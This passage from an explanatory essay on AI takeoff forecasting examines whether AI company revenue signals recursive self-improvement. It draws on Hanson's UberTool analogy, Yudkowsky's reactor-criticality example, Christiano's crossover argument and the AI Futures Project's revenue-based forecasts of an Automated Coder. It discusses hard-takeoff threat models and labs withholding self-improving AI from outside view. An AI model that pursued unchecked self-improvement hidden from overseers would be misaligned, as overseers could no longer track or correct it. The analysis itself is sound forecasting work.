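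Danger may be even harder to see in revenue. Yudkowsky expects the first AI able to end the world to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale at the time, so its developer's revenue could grow smoothly until the world ended.

Revenue gives less warning the longer companies wait to release what they build. If a company sells a model a month after training it, customers can use nearly the same AI abilities as the company's own researchers, and revenue lags mainly because adoption takes time. If a company withholds its best model for a year and uses it to develop the next one, its revenue reflects the abilities of older systems. Outsiders would then need direct tests of the unreleased models to know whether progress was still smooth.

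## What takeoff models take from company growth

People who model an AI takeoff use company growth in three ways. Some treat a company that keeps improving its own tools as an analogy for an AI that improves itself. Others judge how long AI can keep growing fast from a base rate, which is how often past companies sustained fast growth. Since August 2026, one group of forecasters has also used AI companies' revenue in its equations to measure how close AI is to automating its own development.

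### UberTool

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the analogy in 2008, shortly before a long debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In "Fund UberTool?", the first chapter of the collected debate, he asks readers to imagine they are venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to spend millions of dollars on them, sell very little along the way, and use each better version to build the next. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it will expand suddenly and take over most industries.

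The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asks what evidence would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance. He points out that tools often help to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

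The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computers. In 1968 his laboratory demonstrated the mouse, on-screen editing and video calls. Billions of people now use these inventions, but the laboratory never took over anything.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop did not improve the researchers' brains, which contributed most to the research. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document faster but does not make the engineer much better at inventing the next mouse. An AI that does research could improve itself. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky added that a working artificial brain could be made 100 times larger with 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. No company can enlarge or speed up its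 employees' brains in this way. Yudkowsky and Christiano did not settle whether such a change in AI would happen suddenly.

Whether UberTool's plan works depends on the ratio of each round's gain to the gain from the round before. If the first round raises productivity by 10 percentage points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., which never exceeds 20 points. If each round adds nine-tenths as much, the limit is 100 points. If each adds at least as much as the last, there is no limit. Hanson's history suggests that the ratio nearly always falls below one. Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason AI might be different, but it doesn't show that the ratio would stay above one.

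### Three kinds of growth

A single equation covers growth that stays constant, slows with size or speeds up with size:

dx/dt = r × x^(1 + b).

Here x is the size of the company or technology, t is time in years, and r is the growth rate when x is 1. The growth rate stays constant if b is 0, falls as x grows if b is negative, and rises as x grows if b is positive. Each case in the table starts at x = 1 with r = 0.693, which would double x in a year if the growth rate stayed constant.

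| Growth rate | Equation | Size after t years | 1 year | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with size (b = -0.5) | dx/dt = r × x^0.5 | (1 + rt/2)^2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Constant (b = 0) | dx/dt = r × x | e^(rt) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Rises with size (b = 0.5) | dx/dt = r × x^1.5 | 1/(1 - rt/2)^2 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 56 | 1,140 |

In the last case, the first doubling takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five, and the formula reaches infinity after 2.9 years. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then, when the process runs short of energy, materials or something else.

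None of these curves contains a jump, and someone who knew a curve's equation could predict every point on it. But after one year the three sizes are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, close enough that ordinary noise or a change in accounting could easily hide the difference. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic looked like the last row for a while, with shortening doubling times, before growth slowed in the second half of 2026.

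Large companies usually resemble the first row, while Christiano's picture of AI research resembles the last. He described AI making the whole field move twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again after six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into one year.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a more detailed model of this kind in 2023. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for better AI, and AI also does a growing share of the research. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, but they did so much earlier.

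Davidson's model also allows for bottlenecks, which could stop a real UberTool. Suppose research needs labor L and computing power K, and its output is

Y = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily AI labor and computing power can replace each other. Davidson used -0.5, based on the economic cases he considered most similar. With the equal weights assumed here, unlimited AI labor would raise output only fourfold unless computing power also grew. A bottleneck like this can turn accelerating growth back into slowing growth.

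### The reactor example

Yudkowsky's strongest objection to smooth models is that a small change in a feedback loop can decide whether growth happens at all. His example is a nuclear pile, where the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If a pile starts with 1,000 fissions and the factor is 0.999, about 368 remain after 1,000 generations, and the reaction has almost certainly died out after 10,000. If the factor is 0.2 percent higher, at 1.001, and fuel never runs out, there are about 2,700 fissions after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000, and the number keeps growing without limit.

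A pile still gives signs that it is close to this threshold. When the factor k is below 1, each fission started from outside leads to 1/(1 - k) fissions in total, which is 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team used this in 1942 when it built the first pile in Chicago. The physicists measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and predicted roughly which layer would make the pile critical. Once it was critical, its activity doubled only about every two minutes, partly because some neutrons come out seconds after the fission, and the team could easily shut it down.

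In AI, human researchers are like the reactor's outside neutron source. Suppose each unit of progress they make lets AI contribute another 0.9 units, which lets it contribute another 0.81, and so on. Total progress is then ten times what the humans would achieve alone, but it would still stop without them. If the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over several years, people will see research speed up a great deal before it becomes self-sustaining. If finding one missing idea raises the factor from 0.5 to 1.5, the only earlier sign is that research was going twice as fast as humans could manage alone. The reactor is evidence that thresholds can exist, but not of how quickly AI would cross one.

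### Christiano's crossover reply

Christiano accepts that AI may eventually improve itself very fast, but he doubts that it will already be that fast when it overtakes human researchers. If people can double the quality of AI in about a year, an AI that could double its own abilities in a year would already be contributing as much as they do. He sees no reason why AI would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He makes the same argument about human history, where he expects that culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

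Suppose human research doubles the quality of AI once a year. AI working alone starts at a tenth of that speed, and its speed doubles every year, to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6 doublings a year. It passes the humans during the fourth year, when the two together double the quality of AI every six months. Christiano acknowledges that progress speeds up fairly sharply at that point, but the doubling time falls from a year to six months rather than to a few seconds.

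Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speeds being compared. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what would go on the vertical axis of a chart of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly the quality or revenue of AI's output rises at constant spending. Actual AI revenue doesn't meet the spending condition, because AI companies' spending has risen greatly.

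Yudkowsky also argued that AI might become great at improving itself only shortly after becoming mediocre at it. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely being able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. He thought the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour. Christiano's argument holds only if AI's research ability rises fairly steadily through the range where it is useful but still slower than people.

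People's choices could also cause a sudden crossover. Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started using it. For example, if a laboratory kept AI out of its research until the AI was 100 times as fast as its staff, progress would become about 101 times as fast on the day the laboratory started using it. Competition makes such a long delay unlikely, but a law or an agreement between companies could cause one.

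### Fast growth that lasts

Company records are more useful for judging how long a surge will last than for judging whether AI can improve itself. Most successful startups slow down soon after their first burst of growth. They sign up the keenest customers first, and the rest need more persuasion or have less use for the product. Rivals also copy whatever works. As a company grows, it needs more new revenue to keep growing at the same rate. Tripling from $1 million takes $2 million of new revenue, while tripling from $10 billion takes $20 billion. Few companies ever have a second product as successful as the first, which would help them sustain their growth.

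Ordinarily, You and Bye write, one would expect AI growth to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, and eventually to the 20 or 30 percent typical of large technology companies. They quote the research firm Exponential View, which reports that growth at traditional software companies levels off one or two years after a company finds a product many people want.

One online commenter suggested treating exceptions to this pattern as a warning sign. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept more than doubling its revenue every year after reaching a level like $100 billion, that would be evidence that today's AI could become more economically valuable than people realize, or that the companies are making real progress toward AI that could transform the world. The commenter reasoned that most companies don't repeatedly make dramatic improvements to their products, so growth that lasts this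 long implies a series of newly useful ones. The commenter preferred to watch companies that sell AI to its users, which excludes Nvidia.

Anthropic is close to meeting this test. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), about 25 percent more than three months earlier. At that pace, revenue would grow 2.4-fold in a year, which is much slower than Anthropic's growth in the spring but still extraordinary for a company of its size.

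The test can give a false alarm because revenue can keep rising after AI stops improving. You and Bye estimate that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and AI then stops improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopt the existing technology. A few years of fast growth could therefore reflect one very useful generation of products with many potential buyers.

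Falling prices can hide progress in revenue data. If customers use five times as much AI and the price per unit falls by 60 percent, revenue doubles. If the price falls by 80 percent, revenue doesn't change. A slowdown in revenue growth therefore isn't strong evidence that AI has stopped becoming more useful, unless growth in usage has slowed too.

### Revenue as an input to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI would speed up AI research, so the date matters for takeoff.

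The group's model originally relied on time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the result also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this setting could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

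*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two methods in August. One uses revenue and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. So far, the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The fitted curve is

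R = R₀ × 10^((E - E₀)/15),

where R is revenue, E is the index score, and R₀ and E₀ are their present values. The forecasters guess how much the leading developer will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, and use the curve to find the matching score. The rest of the model estimates when AI will reach that score, taking into account the growth of data centers and the help that AI gives to research. This is an advantage over simply extending revenue along a calendar, because the forecast changes if the supply of computing power does.

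The index was rising by 15 points a year in August, so the curve alone implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected a slowdown, so they used a median of five- to sevenfold. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and that even without these factors, revenue might not rise exponentially with ability.

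The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the exact revenue threshold. Suppose the leading developer earns $65 billion a year now and will earn $1 trillion a year when coding is fully automated. At sixfold annual growth, that takes about 18 months. Tripling the threshold to $3 trillion extends this to about 26 months, while keeping the $1 trillion threshold but assuming threefold annual growth extends it to about 30.

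Coding uplift needs a similar guess, but its endpoint is easier to estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the speedup's excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The excess must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

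Lifland and colleagues combined all three methods, giving uplift the most weight. After personal adjustments, they reached these forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that AI development goes as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
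| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent. The same people chose the settings for each method, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried to choose the settings before looking at the results. The methods also share the part of the model that estimates how fast AI will improve.

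Readers of the AI Futures Project forecast objected that revenue can understate or overstate how capable AI models are. If several companies have equally good models, competition may hold down revenue no matter how capable the models become. Revenue may also rise without any improvement in the models, because companies are paying for trial projects or because suppliers are lending customers the money to buy.

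Some evidence suggests that revenue and research speed do not always rise together. In an earlier comparison with *AI 2027*, the revenue of leading AI companies had reached about 80 percent of the scenario's prediction, but the speedup of AI research had reached only 17 percent, according to the blog Second Thoughts. Part of the gap arose because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

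In the autumn of 2026 the gap reversed. Anthropic grew from $65 billion at the end of July to a reported $81 billion at the end of October, while growth of five- to sevenfold a year would have taken it to between $97 billion and $106 billion. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent.

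All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. None of the simple extrapolations in their November update uses revenue. METR's estimate is rough, since it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate, and three months of revenue is a short record. Still, someone who relied on revenue alone would have changed their forecast in the opposite direction.

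### Six years of tripling

Extrapolating AI revenue growth far enough gives an absurdly large number. You and Bye calculate that if revenue keeps tripling every year, or growing roughly tenfold every two years, it will match today's world economy in about six years. Starting from $105 billion, that rate gives about $1 trillion after two years, $10 trillion after four and $105 trillion after six. On the same trend, the leading AI companies would match the largest technology companies within one or two years.

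You and Bye call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Growth normally slows as a product reaches most of its buyers, but AI companies would have to add about $95 trillion in annual sales in the calculation's last two years. Revenue also overstates a company's contribution to world output, because it includes what the company pays other companies for supplies. If an AI company buys computing power for $60 and sells its service for $100, it adds $40 to output.

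The calculation is more useful for setting a deadline. Either AI revenue growth slows within about six years, or AI reshapes the world economy. If growth follows a series of S-curves, as You and Bye suggest, the slowdown in late 2026 could be the end of the surge in coding agents or the end of AI's fast growth altogether. We can't tell which from revenue until the next surge comes or doesn't.

### Tools kept inside the laboratory

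UberTool planned to keep its best tools for itself, and an AI company has a similar choice because the computing power that serves customers can also run AI researchers. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research, then swaps the two shares because its newest AI is so useful for research. If prices and efficiency stay the same, research gets 50 percent more computing power and revenue falls by a third.
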